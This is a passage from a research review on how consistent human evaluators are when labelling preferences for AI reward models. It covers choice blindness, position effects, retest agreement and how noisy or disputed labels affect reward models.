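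The average kappa between evaluators fell from 0.59 with the old screen to 0.46 with the new one, but the task had also changed. With the old screen, people picked the best of five summaries, while with the new one they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked. The evaluators were also new to the tool, and kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. Each version used a different batch of 500 articles, so the study can't show whether anyone would have judged the same summaries differently.

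All six evaluators said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it. That evaluator's average agreement with the others rose from 0.44 to 0.46, while everyone else's fell by 0.10 to 0.23. Highlighting might have drawn people's attention to different words. But the evaluator who never used it had also agreed least with the others to begin with, so their agreement may have had less room to fall.

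The new screen also recorded how often evaluators changed their top choice before submitting it. Gooding and colleagues found a significant relationship between these changes and agreement, and suggest that the changes reveal uncertainty. Recording them could therefore help identify close calls without asking anyone to judge the same item twice.

### Which answer comes first

Where studies of human comparisons report how often each position won, the differences are small and don't all point the same way.

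| Source | First option won | Second option won |
|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 43% | 37% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 32.0% | 37.1% |
| *Ideation Arena* | 44.4% | 45.0% |

Dsouza and Kovatchev checked whether position explained the six-point gap in their data. When students scored the replies one at a time, those that had come first in the pairs still earned the top score more often, 23 percent of the time compared with 16 percent for the others. The researchers therefore attributed the gap to quality. Bansal and colleagues' five-point gap is in the opposite direction and could be due to chance.

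Position can affect individual answers even when its average effect is small. If half the evaluators favour the left and half the right, the two habits cancel out in the totals. Position may also matter much more when evaluators have little else to go on. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

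A four-to-one preference corresponds to a difference of about 1.4 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. If two outputs were equally good, a position effect of that size would give the one on the favoured side an 80 percent chance of being chosen. If one output were three points better but on the other side, its chance would fall from 95 to 83 percent. Even if position caused the whole gap in Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, the effect there would be only 0.15 points, enough to raise an even chance to 54 percent.

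Shuffling the sides stops a position effect from favouring one model over another, but the effect still adds noise to the data. Measuring the effect directly would require repeating comparisons in both the original and the swapped order.

### Knowing that the answers will train an AI

People may also answer differently depending on how they think their answers will be used. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so turning down an unfair offer costs that player money.

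Participants decided whether to accept offers from other people or from an AI. The researchers told some of them that their decisions would train an AI to make offers. Across five experiments, these participants changed their decisions to teach the AI to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training. WashU Arts & Sciences, part of the researchers' university, says each experiment had about 200 to 300 participants and payouts were between $1 and $6.

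Participants who had trained an AI also kept up their new behaviour when they returned to play again, even though the researchers told them that their decisions would no longer train one. Treiman and colleagues describe this as a habit. If something similar happens with preference data, an evaluator's earlier assignments could influence later ones even after the instructions change.

The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. In WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests people may not have been thinking about the AI's future at all, and the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) ran three more experiments to test whether people change their behavior intuitively, because of social norms, or deliberately,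 for personal gain.

Repeating comparisons would not reveal this kind of effect, because professional evaluators nearly always know that they are training an AI and so the effect would be present both times. Suppose Ana would send the blunt letter to her own landlord but thinks an assistant ought to be polite. As an evaluator, she could pick the polite letter every time. Her test-retest agreement would be perfect, but the reward model would learn something other than what she wants as a user.

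It isn't clear that the developer should prefer Ana's private choice, since she may have good reasons for holding an assistant to a different standard. But a developer who wants to know what users like should be careful about relying on people who are trying to teach the model how to behave. Participants in the ultimatum game didn't compare chat replies, so the size of any such effect in preference data is unknown. A simple test would be to give two groups the same pairs and tell only one group that its choices will train a model.

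### Choices that people didn't notice had been swapped

Wu tested whether people would notice if a computer misreported their choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness". In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the wrong one. The participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

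In Wu's version, 50 people recruited online each saw 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset, side by side, and selected the better reply in each pair. On ten of the 20 trials, they then saw a new page with a single reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to explain their choice. On four of those ten trials, the page showed the reply they had rejected. The reply wasn't labeled A or B, and participants couldn't go back to compare the two.

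Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent. The objections came from 11 of the 50 participants.

The 9 percent figure includes only swaps where the participant wrote, in a box meant for explaining their choice, that the page was showing the wrong reply. Nobody asked participants whether the reply on the screen was the one they had chosen. Anyone who noticed but said nothing, perhaps because they assumed it was a glitch or didn't want to cause trouble with a paid task, counted as not noticing. So did anyone who only criticized the reply. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had never objected described the swap. Together with the 11 who had objected, they made up 40 percent of participants, although the questionnaire itself may have made some of them suspicious.

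The explanations give a better idea of what people remembered. Wu had several language models identify which of the two replies each explanation referred to, then checked the models' answers by hand.

| Explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the page shows the wrong reply | 18 | 9.0% |
| Matches the reply the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matches the swapped reply on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
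| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

In the third row, people seem to have adopted the other reply. One participant praised "a clear list of steps" that appeared only in the reply they had rejected. Another had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, when shown the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, described it as specific and accurate.

But explanations that matched the original choice were more common, by 69 to 42. One person wrote that the reply went into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of the reply they had chosen but not of the one on the screen. Wu calls this implicit memory, meaning that people's original choice influenced what they wrote even though they didn't report the swap. A simpler explanation is that people may have decided on their reason while comparing the replies, then typed it without rereading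 the page. In both cases, they had a reason for their original choice and still gave it after the swap.

These counts are approximate. A second group of language models rechecked only the explanations that seemed to match the swapped reply and moved 13 of them to other categories, so this check could only shrink the third row. Two replies to the same prompt also share some content, and people had just read both, so they could mention something from the rejected reply even when nothing had been swapped. The 300 explanations from ordinary trials could show how often this happens.

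Wu argues that people partly construct their preferences while being asked about them, and that choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped, is evidence of this in preference data. The experiment shows that people's explanations can be unreliable. It is much weaker evidence that they had no preference, because people can have a preference and still miss a swap. If Ana always picks the blunt letter over the polite one, she would pass a test-retest check. But she might fail Wu's test by glancing at the next page, trusting the heading and writing "clear and well written" under the polite letter. Ben, who chooses by tossing a coin, would fail the test-retest check but could pass Wu's test by remembering which letter he clicked.

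Research on moral attitudes supports the same conclusion. According to Wu, participants in those studies noticed between a third and a half of the swaps at the time, even though the issues were contested and many participants presumably held real opinions on them. Missing a swap therefore doesn't prove that someone has no preference.

The material may also have made swaps easy to miss. Participants agreed with the choices already in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1 percent of the time, barely more than chance, probably because many of the pairs were close in quality or because participants weren't reading carefully. Either way, they would have had little reason to remember which reply they had picked.

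The swaps also happened after people had made their choice. In an ordinary project, the software records the click and nobody exchanges the replies afterwards, so the 91 percent of swaps that went unchallenged doesn't mean that 91 percent of preference labels are wrong. (Wu also flipped labels on purpose to see how reward models cope, but that was a separate experiment.)

Choice blindness could affect the data if people choose differently later because they believe they chose the reply they had rejected. Wu cites earlier studies in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and swapping their political answers shifted how they intended to vote. To test this with chat replies, researchers could show people the same pairs again a few days later and check whether they repeat their original choice less often after a swap. If people normally repeat 68 percent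 of their choices, as in the three-day chat study, detecting a ten-point drop would take about 360 swapped pairs and 360 ordinary ones.

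## How much disagreement is inconsistency, and how much is difference of opinion?

Inconsistency may account for most of the disagreement between evaluators. In two studies that measured how often people agreed with themselves and with each other on the same items, inconsistency explained roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the disagreement, but neither study used chat replies. Researchers who have read disputed chat comparisons attribute most of the disputes to taste, although they didn't ask anyone the same question twice.

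### Agreement with oneself and with others

When Ana and Ben pick different rent letters, they may want different things, or one of them may have answered differently from usual. Suppose Ana picks the blunt letter with probability p and Ben with probability q, and every answer is independent of the others. Ana gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², and Ben with probability q² + (1 − q)². They agree with each other with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting this from the average of their two retest rates gives

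mean retest agreement − agreement with each other

= ½[(p − q)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − q))²]

= (p − q)²

(This is derived here from the definitions and doesn't come from any of the studies.)

If Ana and Ben have the same choice probability, the gap between their average retest rate and their agreement rate is zero, however inconsistent they are. For example, if both pick the blunt letter 75 percent of the time, each repeats their own answer 62.5 percent of the time and matches the other's answer just as often. Only a stable difference between them produces a gap. If Ana picks the blunt letter 95 percent of the time and Ben 55 percent, their retest rates average 70.5 percent and they agree 54.5 percent of the time. The gap is 16 points, or 0.16, which is the square of the 0.4 difference between their choice probabilities.

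The same relation splits disagreement into two parts:

disagreement between people = average inconsistency + (p − q)²

Over many comparisons, the last term becomes the average squared difference. The formula also works for a whole pool of evaluators. In the group where 75 people always choose the blunt letter and 25 always choose the polite one, nobody is inconsistent, so all the disagreement is difference of opinion. All of it is inconsistency in the group where everyone has a 75 percent chance of choosing the blunt letter.

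Memory breaks the assumption of independence. In the earlier example, repeating 40 percent of answers from memory raised retest agreement from 62.5 to 77.5 percent, but it would leave Ana and Ben's agreement with each other at 62.5 percent. The 15-point gap would make their choice probabilities appear to differ by 39 points, although they are the same. Drift usually lowers retest agreement, which makes people seem to differ less than they do.

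The gap also includes stable differences that have nothing to do with taste. Ben may have misread the instructions or may always pick the longer letter to save time.

Small differences of opinion are hard to detect because the formula squares them. If Ana picks the blunt letter 80 percent of the time and Ben picks it 60 percent of the time, their average agreement with themselves is only four percentage points higher than their agreement with each other. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, a researcher would need about 2,400 repeated comparisons and another 2,400 judged by both people, even if all the answers were independent.

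### Two studies with both rates

The crowdworkers in Abercrombie and colleagues' study contradicted their own labels 25.8 percent of the time and each other's 33.3 percent of the time. The rate at which two people disagree is the average rate at which they contradict themselves plus a term for their difference of opinion, which is half the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities of choosing each label. Inconsistency therefore accounts for 25.8 / 33.3, or 77 percent, of the disagreement.

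The translation students who made pairwise choices had an alpha of 0.51 with themselves and 0.24 with each other, so inconsistency accounts for roughly (1 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.24), or 64 percent, of their disagreement. There were only 14 students, and they varied a lot, so the true share could be anywhere from about half to four-fifths.

The true shares are higher if some of these people remembered their earlier answers, and lower if their standards drifted. Memory is the bigger worry for the translation students, who repeated items within one task, while drift is more plausible over the crowdworkers' two-week interval.

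This calculation doesn't work with rates from different studies. People in the three-day chat study repeated 68 percent of their choices, and the evaluators for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives −5 points, which is impossible for a squared difference. The result is negative because the two groups judged different material.

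### A vote among three evaluators

Stiennon and colleagues published no retest rate for their summarization project, but they did report how combining evaluators' answers affected agreement with the researchers. On the training comparisons that enough evaluators had judged, a single evaluator agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the majority choice of three evaluators did so 77 percent of the time.

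Suppose first that every comparison has a better summary and that everyone, including the researchers, picks the worse one at the same rate e. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.72

which gives an error rate of about 17 percent. A majority of three is then right 92 percent of the time, and it agrees with a researcher on 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or 78 percent, of comparisons.

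Now suppose that everyone agrees on 44 percent of comparisons and tosses a coin on the other 56 percent. Two people again agree 72 percent of the time. But voting doesn't help, because the majority of three coin tosses is no better than one toss at predicting a fourth.

| | One evaluator agrees with a researcher | Majority of three agrees with a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone errs on 17% of comparisons | 72% | 78% |
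| 56% of comparisons are coin tosses | 72% | 72% |
| Observed | 72% | 77% |

The observed rate is close to the first prediction, so coin tosses could explain some of the disagreement but not all of it. If a fifth of the comparisons were coin tosses and people erred on 13 percent of the rest, the majority would agree with a researcher 77 percent of the time.

Another set of comparisons supports the same conclusion. Evaluators agreed with each other on 68.6 percent of them and with researchers on 77.7 percent. If evaluators and researchers have different but uniform error rates, a majority of three evaluators should agree with a researcher about 86 percent of the time. In practice, majorities from groups of three or more agreed with a researcher 84.4 percent of the time, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points.

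Voting can't separate inconsistency from difference of opinion, though. The "17 percent error" could mean that every evaluator makes a mistake on 17 percent of comparisons, or that a different 17 percent of evaluators firmly prefer the other summary each time. A majority of three people drawn at random from either rent letter group would choose the blunt letter about 84 percent of the time. Adding voters wouldn't help if each person still answers only once.

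Evaluators can split because they have different opinions or because each of them is unsure. In one comparison from Stiennon and colleagues' data, seven evaluators chose between two summaries of a post by a bride-to-be who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. The first summary covered more of her post but wrongly said that she doubted whether to try on dresses at all. The second was accurate but missed the general point. Four evaluators chose the first and three chose the second. The four may have cared most about coverage and the three about accuracy, in which case nearly all would choose the same way again. Or all seven may have been torn, in which case about half would switch.

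### Disputed chat replies

The case for difference of opinion comes mainly from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied two collections of chat comparisons. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one. They also restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

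A pair counted as "diverging" if people disagreed about which reply was better, unless everyone had called it a tie or expressed only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverged, and weighted kappa was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, 24 percent diverged, and weighted kappa was 0.389.

Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several.

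| Likely cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two levels of detail on Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
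| Safety | Whether to discuss physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model | Whether to attempt a garbled equation | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of challenging a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A false statement in one reply | 14% | 24% |

Errors are much rarer in this table than matters of style and interpretation, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from "individual predilections" and isn't simple noise. But they didn't retest anyone, so the table is good evidence of what people disagreed about but weaker evidence that each person's view was stable. For example, if one reply has 356 words and the other 53, some people may always want the short one, while others may want detail on one day and a quick answer on another. A reader would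 write down "length" as the reason for the disagreement in both cases.

The share of diverging pairs doesn't settle it either. Suppose four evaluators have identical preferences but each picks the worse reply 12 percent of the time. All four agree only if none of them slips or all of them do, so they split on 1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴, or 40 percent, of pairs. That is almost exactly the rate in MultiPref, without any difference of opinion. (The calculation ignores ties and slight preferences.)

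Disagreement is harder to dismiss as noise when people strongly prefer opposite replies. On 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one person judged the first reply significantly better and at least one judged the second significantly better. Some of this disagreement may still be inconsistency, because people in the three-day chat study did not repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences.

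### Looking for patterns across items

Researchers can also look for stable differences without repeating a question. If Ana consistently prefers short replies, she should pick the shorter reply more often than her colleagues do across hundreds of different pairs. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement in language data, and many of them use methods that could find such patterns.

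The oldest of these methods assume that each item has one true label and estimate how often each person gets it wrong. They treat all disagreement as error, so they can't show whether any of it is difference of opinion. Newer methods train a model to predict each person's answers separately, or give each person a numerical profile that the model combines with the text. If the profile helps predict the person's answers on new items, the person has some stable tendency. But these methods can't identify a one-off opinion. If Ana firmly prefers the polite letter in one pair for reasons that apply to no other, her choice will look the same as a slip.

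Demographic traits seem to be a poor substitute for a person's own record of ratings. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026, *Who and What?*) modelled ratings of offensive and hateful language, giving every person and every text its own baseline. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no trait they tested, such as age, gender or education, had a clear effect by itself. Some traits mattered in combination with the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. People may have held different views even where traits had no clear effect, since the personal baselines would absorb any general tendency to be strict or lenient.

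### People who reviewed their own labels

Another approach is to ask people whether they stand by their answers. In *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could choose more than one label and explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, the same people saw everyone's labels and explanations for each pair, without names, and said whether each explanation made sense for its label.

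The annotators upheld 88.6 percent of their own 1,933 explanations. The researchers counted a label as an error for an item only if none of the annotators who had chosen that label upheld their own explanation for it.

| Labels included | Alpha between people |
|---|---|
| All original labels | 0.35 |
| Only those the person upheld | 0.50 |
| Only those at least two of the other three people upheld | 0.69 |

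In one item, four people read that newspaper preprints might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents" and judged whether they could cost as much as $5. One answered yes, one answered no, and two answered that the text left it open. On review, the first two rejected their own explanations, which left everyone in agreement that the text left it open. However, two of the three people who hadn't answered no thought that the rejected "no" made sense.

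Removing the labels that people had given and then rejected themselves lowered disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, from 0.65 to 0.50, or by about a quarter. This is a rough measure, because removing labels also changes the disagreement expected by chance. Removing the labels that colleagues rejected lowered disagreement by about half, but that drop is a poorer measure of error. Colleagues may reject a label because they hold a different view, and deleting minority views raises agreement even when those views aren't errors.

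A quarter is much less than the 64 to 77 percent that the retest studies attribute to inconsistency. The tasks differ, and the methods also measure different things. Someone who rereads their old explanation may accept it, yet choose a different label if they started afresh. Reviewing labels therefore finds the mistakes people will admit to but misses most of the inconsistency on close calls, where an answer can be unstable without being a mistake. It may also overcount mistakes, because people saw their colleagues' explanations and some may have been persuaded to abandon a defensible answer.

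### Splitting the variation with a statistical model

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a general way to describe these sources of disagreement. In their framework, the label that person i gives item j on occasion t depends on five things:

- μj, the shared view of the item
- δij, the person's own stable view of it, compared with the shared one
- βj, how hard the item is for everyone
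- ρi, the person's general tendencies, such as carelessness or strictness
- σijt, noise on that occasion

In preference data, δ represents difference of opinion and σ represents inconsistency. A single answer reflects both, so researchers need repeated answers from the same evaluator to separate them item by item.

Chew and colleagues fitted simplified versions to the sentence data. They first counted any departure from the consensus label as an error. On the model's log-odds scale, the chance of an error varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74), less between people (0.30) and least between occasions (0.22). They then counted as errors only the labels that people had rejected themselves. The chance of an error now varied little between items (0.05) and much more between people (1.19).

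A typical person in the second analysis rejected about 7 percent of their own labels. A person one standard deviation more self-critical would reject about 21 percent, and a person one standard deviation less self-critical would reject about 2 percent. People therefore differed in how readily they retracted a label, which isn't the same as disagreeing about the sentences.

The stronger evidence for difference of opinion comes from ambiguous items, where the odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher but the odds of retracting a label were about a third lower. We would expect this if ambiguous sentences allow several readings and each person stands by their own. The ninefold figure is partly circular, though, because Chew and colleagues used the labels themselves to decide which items were ambiguous.

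They also found that some people were especially likely to accept certain others' labels, and concluded that the data fit individual views better than a single shared truth. They conceded that two people might also agree because both use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples. In four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own work, which could also produce some of this pattern. With only four people in the study, any estimate of how much people vary is unreliable.

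The framework has a term for noise, but these results don't measure the kind of noise that matters most for retests. The occasion term appears to capture whether one round had more errors overall. If Ana changed ten labels in one direction and ten in the other, the overall rate would stay the same, and her changes would end up in the model's leftover variation, together with any stable opinions about particular items.

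### What a reward model does with a disputed pair

The distinction matters most when a developer decides what to do about disagreement. Suppose an assistant trained on the rent letters learns to write blunt ones. If every user would choose the blunt letter 75 percent of the time, each usually gets the kind they prefer. But if 75 users always want bluntness and 25 always want politeness, a quarter of users get the wrong letter every time. Collecting more votes would make the developer more certain that most users prefer bluntness, but it wouldn't help those 25, who need an assistant that asks or learns what they want.

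Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give two replies closer scores when people disagree about which is better. For one model, trained on HelpSteer2 scores averaged across people, the gap between the two scores was 1.57 points when people agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, 1.34 when they disagreed strongly, and 0.86 when most called a tie. The model therefore separated disputed pairs a little less than agreed ones, but scored them more like clear wins than like ties.

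The researchers also checked whether a small lead in a reward model's scores could identify disputed pairs. Given one strongly disputed pair and one that people agreed on, guessing would identify the disputed pair 50 percent of the time. The ordinary reward models did so 40 to 49 percent of the time. Training on every individual answer instead of the majority answer didn't fix this.

Zhang and colleagues then built reward models that predict a spread of scores for each reply as well as an average. A reply that some people love and others hate gets a wide spread. The best version for each dataset identified the disputed pair 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 65 percent on HelpSteer2, which is an improvement but far from reliable. The spread also mixes inconsistency with difference of opinion because the training data contain no repeat judgments, so such a model would learn the same spread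 from both rent letter groups.

AI judges, which developers use to compare models, can turn the same problem into a consistent bias. On MultiPref, a language model judge named a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8 percent of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1 percent). When people were split over whether an assistant should answer or refuse, the judge preferred the answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent, with the rest ties, so a developer who had chosen a cautious policy would see its model score lower for following it.

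### Random errors and reversed close calls

Wu tested how much wrong labels harm reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a random 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset. Wu trained two reward models on this data, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion, then tested them on unaltered data.

For the small model, the preferred reply's average lead halved when about 16 percent of labels were wrong, compared with 33 percent for the larger model. Accuracy hardly changed at first, falling by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels swapped. Wu presents the shrinking lead as a hidden failure because developers usually monitor accuracy.

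Random inconsistency in labels mostly makes a reward model less confident. If 95 percent of people prefer response A to response B and 16 percent of labels are swapped at random, about 80 percent of the recorded choices favour A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead should fall from about 3 points to 1.4, but A would still score higher.

Swapped labels still do harm. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the small model's choices differed from those of a model trained on the original labels on 11 percent of the test pairs. With 30 percent swapped, they differed on 20 percent. The small model also relied more on length as the labels got worse, with the correlation between a reply's length and its score rising from 0.16 to 0.29.

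Wu then swapped 30 percent of labels in two ways. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest leads preserved most of the signal, but swapping them on the pairs with the smallest leads removed nearly all of it. After the second swap, the small model reversed 40 percent of its choices, close to the 44 percent it reversed when a random half of all labels were swapped.

This is worrying because people are probably least consistent on close calls. But Wu reversed all of the closest pairs, whereas an evaluator who guesses on close calls will get about half of them wrong. Guessing adds noise without teaching the model the opposite preference. Wu's result is a better guide to what could happen if evaluators shared a bias that decided close calls, such as a preference for confident language.

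### Whether to leave out disputed comparisons

A developer might discard the comparisons people find difficult. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model got worse when they discarded low-confidence answers, but they did filter the data they used to choose between reward models. For each evaluator, they found the confidence level above which the researchers agreed with the evaluator's answers 80 percent of the time on average, and kept only the answers above it.

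Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same summaries to test how agreement affects reward models. From the comparisons that more than one person had judged, they drew four training sets of 2,000 each. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a balanced range, and one was chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

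The model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
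|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

High-agreement comparisons were best for teaching a model to recognize factual consistency, probably because people agree that a false summary is worse. The balanced set was best for coherence and relevance, where people have to weigh one quality against another, but it was much worse than the high-agreement set for consistency. The random and balanced sets had a similar range of agreement, so it is hard to attribute the differences between their results to the range alone. The study covers only summarization.

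The low-agreement model would have performed poorly whatever caused the disagreement. In one of Gooding and Mansoor's examples, 22 people compared two summaries of a post about a road trip and split 11 to 11. If all 22 were undecided, either summary would do, and the developer would lose little by dropping the pair. If 11 people firmly preferred each summary, the pair would be useless for a reward model that gives each summary a single score, but it could be among the most informative for an assistant that adapts to each user.

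## Is there a settled preference behind an unstable answer?

An unstable answer may well have a settled preference behind it, because people with firm tastes still change their answers when two options are close. But people also change their answers when they form a preference on the spot or have none at all, and we can't tell from the preference data collected so far how common each case is. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to separate these cases in two large sets of ratings, but many of the inconsistencies they count have simpler explanations.

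### Three ways to explain a changed answer

Suppose Ana compares the same two rent letters twice, picking the blunt one in March and the polite one in May. Economists often explain such changes with random utility, the idea that people perceive fixed values with some error. The Bradley-Terry model is based on this idea. If the two letters are worth nearly the same to her, she will switch often, even though her tastes never change.

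The psychologist Paul Slovic argued instead that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1971. Offered a 90 percent chance of winning $4 or a 10 percent chance of winning $40, many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. They seem to focus more on the size of the prize when pricing a bet and more on the chance of winning when choosing one. If people were only making random slips, the opposite reversal should be about as common, but it is much rarer. Wu's choice-blindness experiment, in which people failed to notice most swaps of their chosen reply, also fits Slovic's argument.

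A third possibility is that Ana has no preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers on many policy issues hardly predicted their answers to the same questions later. He called these answers non-attitudes. People gave them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, later researchers found that answers change greatly when a survey offers "don't know" as an option.

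These explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Same question again | New wording, same meaning | Close calls and clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference, read with error | Some answers change, equally in both directions | No more changes than with a plain repeat | Most changes are in close calls |
| Preference built on the spot | Few changes if the same considerations come to mind | More changes, often in one direction | Most changes are where each output is better in a different way |
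| No preference | Half the answers change | Half change, unless the wording suggests an answer | As many changes in clear cases as in close calls |

If different considerations come to Ana's mind at random each time she is asked, her answers will look exactly like those of someone who reads a fixed preference with error. Researchers can separate these two explanations by rewording the question, but not by repeating it.

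### Asking more than twice

A single retest can't easily distinguish even a fixed preference from no preference. Suppose a group repeats 75 percent of its answers to a two-way choice. This could happen if everyone has a mild preference and picks their favourite about 85 percent of the time, or if half the group is certain and the other half chooses at random.

A third round doesn't distinguish the two groups. In both, half of the people who switched answers in the second round switch back in the third, and a sixth of those who didn't switch in the second round switch in the third. Over ten rounds, however, 21 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second would give the same answer every time.

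Three rounds can still identify lasting changes of mind. If Ana picks a given letter with the same probability p each time, she switches in the second round with probability 2p(1 − p), and the probability that she switches and then switches back in the third is p(1 − p). So half of all switches should reverse in the next round, whatever p is. If people had changed their minds for good, few switches would reverse.

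### Moral dilemmas, kidneys, lotteries and films

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five others. People rated whether someone should go ahead on a seven-point scale with "neither" in the middle. They rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognize.

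On average, 49 percent of ratings changed. About half of those changes affected only the strength of the verdict. The rest changed the verdict itself, with 14 percent of all ratings crossing the midpoint and another 11 percent moving onto or off it, so about 75 percent of ratings kept the same verdict. At most about 80 percent of the people who had first taken a side took the same side again. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, the same as in an earlier study of such dilemmas and within the range for other tests of moral judgment.

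Most of this switching came from many people rather than a few erratic ones. If everyone had a 14 percent chance of crossing the midpoint on each dilemma, 40 percent of people would never cross it, 40 percent would cross it once and 16 percent twice. The actual figures were 46, 33 and 16 percent.

Most people also did not change their minds for good. Of the 288, 241 completed a third round, and the odds of crossing the midpoint were about five times higher for someone who had crossed it before. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as evidence against reasoned changes of mind, which should last. Only 19 percent of the first set of crossings came from people who said that thinking or talking about a dilemma had changed their mind.

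The result doesn't show that people lacked moral views. Someone choosing at random would change sides half the time, so if random choice caused every change, about 28 percent of the judgments would have been random. The rate of change ranged from 8 percent on one dilemma to 20 percent on another, which suggests that some dilemmas were closer calls than others. The same reasoning applies to the three-day chat retest, where people failed to repeat 32 percent of their choices. Ignoring ties, anywhere from none to 64 percent of those comparisons could have been decided at random.

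The rate of change was lower in an experiment on kidney allocation. People chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On average, they changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18 percent of the time.

Economists have collected similar data on choices between lotteries. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked people to choose between the same 100 pairs of lotteries on two occasions, and used the answers to compare theories of choice. In experiments of this kind, people typically reverse between a fifth and a third of their choices.

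Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, had people rate the same films several times on a five-star scale. The root-mean-square difference between two ratings of the same film was 0.56 to 0.82 stars. To compare this with the other studies, suppose someone truly likes one film half a star more than another. With errors of that size, and ignoring rounding to whole stars, the better-liked film would get the lower score 18 to 27 percent of the time. If the person rated both films again, the film that scored higher the first time would do so again about 61 to 70 percent of the time.

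| Judgment | Time between answers | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two chat replies | 3 days | 32% |
| Better of two translations | Another section of the task | About 25% |
| Moral dilemmas, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 6 to 8 days | 25% |
| Controversial kidney allocations | Ten sessions in two weeks | 10–18% |
| Choices between lotteries | Varies | About 20–33% |

These figures are not good evidence that evaluators of AI outputs are unusually inconsistent. The chat figure is near the top of the range, but it comes from ten people, and its margin of error includes most of the other figures. The rates also depend on how close the options were, and nobody matched that across these studies. An average over ten sessions is also not quite the same measure as a single retest.

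People may care less about being consistent when they judge chat replies than when they make moral judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who condemns capital punishment on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday owes an explanation. Choosing between two chat replies, such as two drafts of a letter to a landlord, is probably more like choosing a meal.

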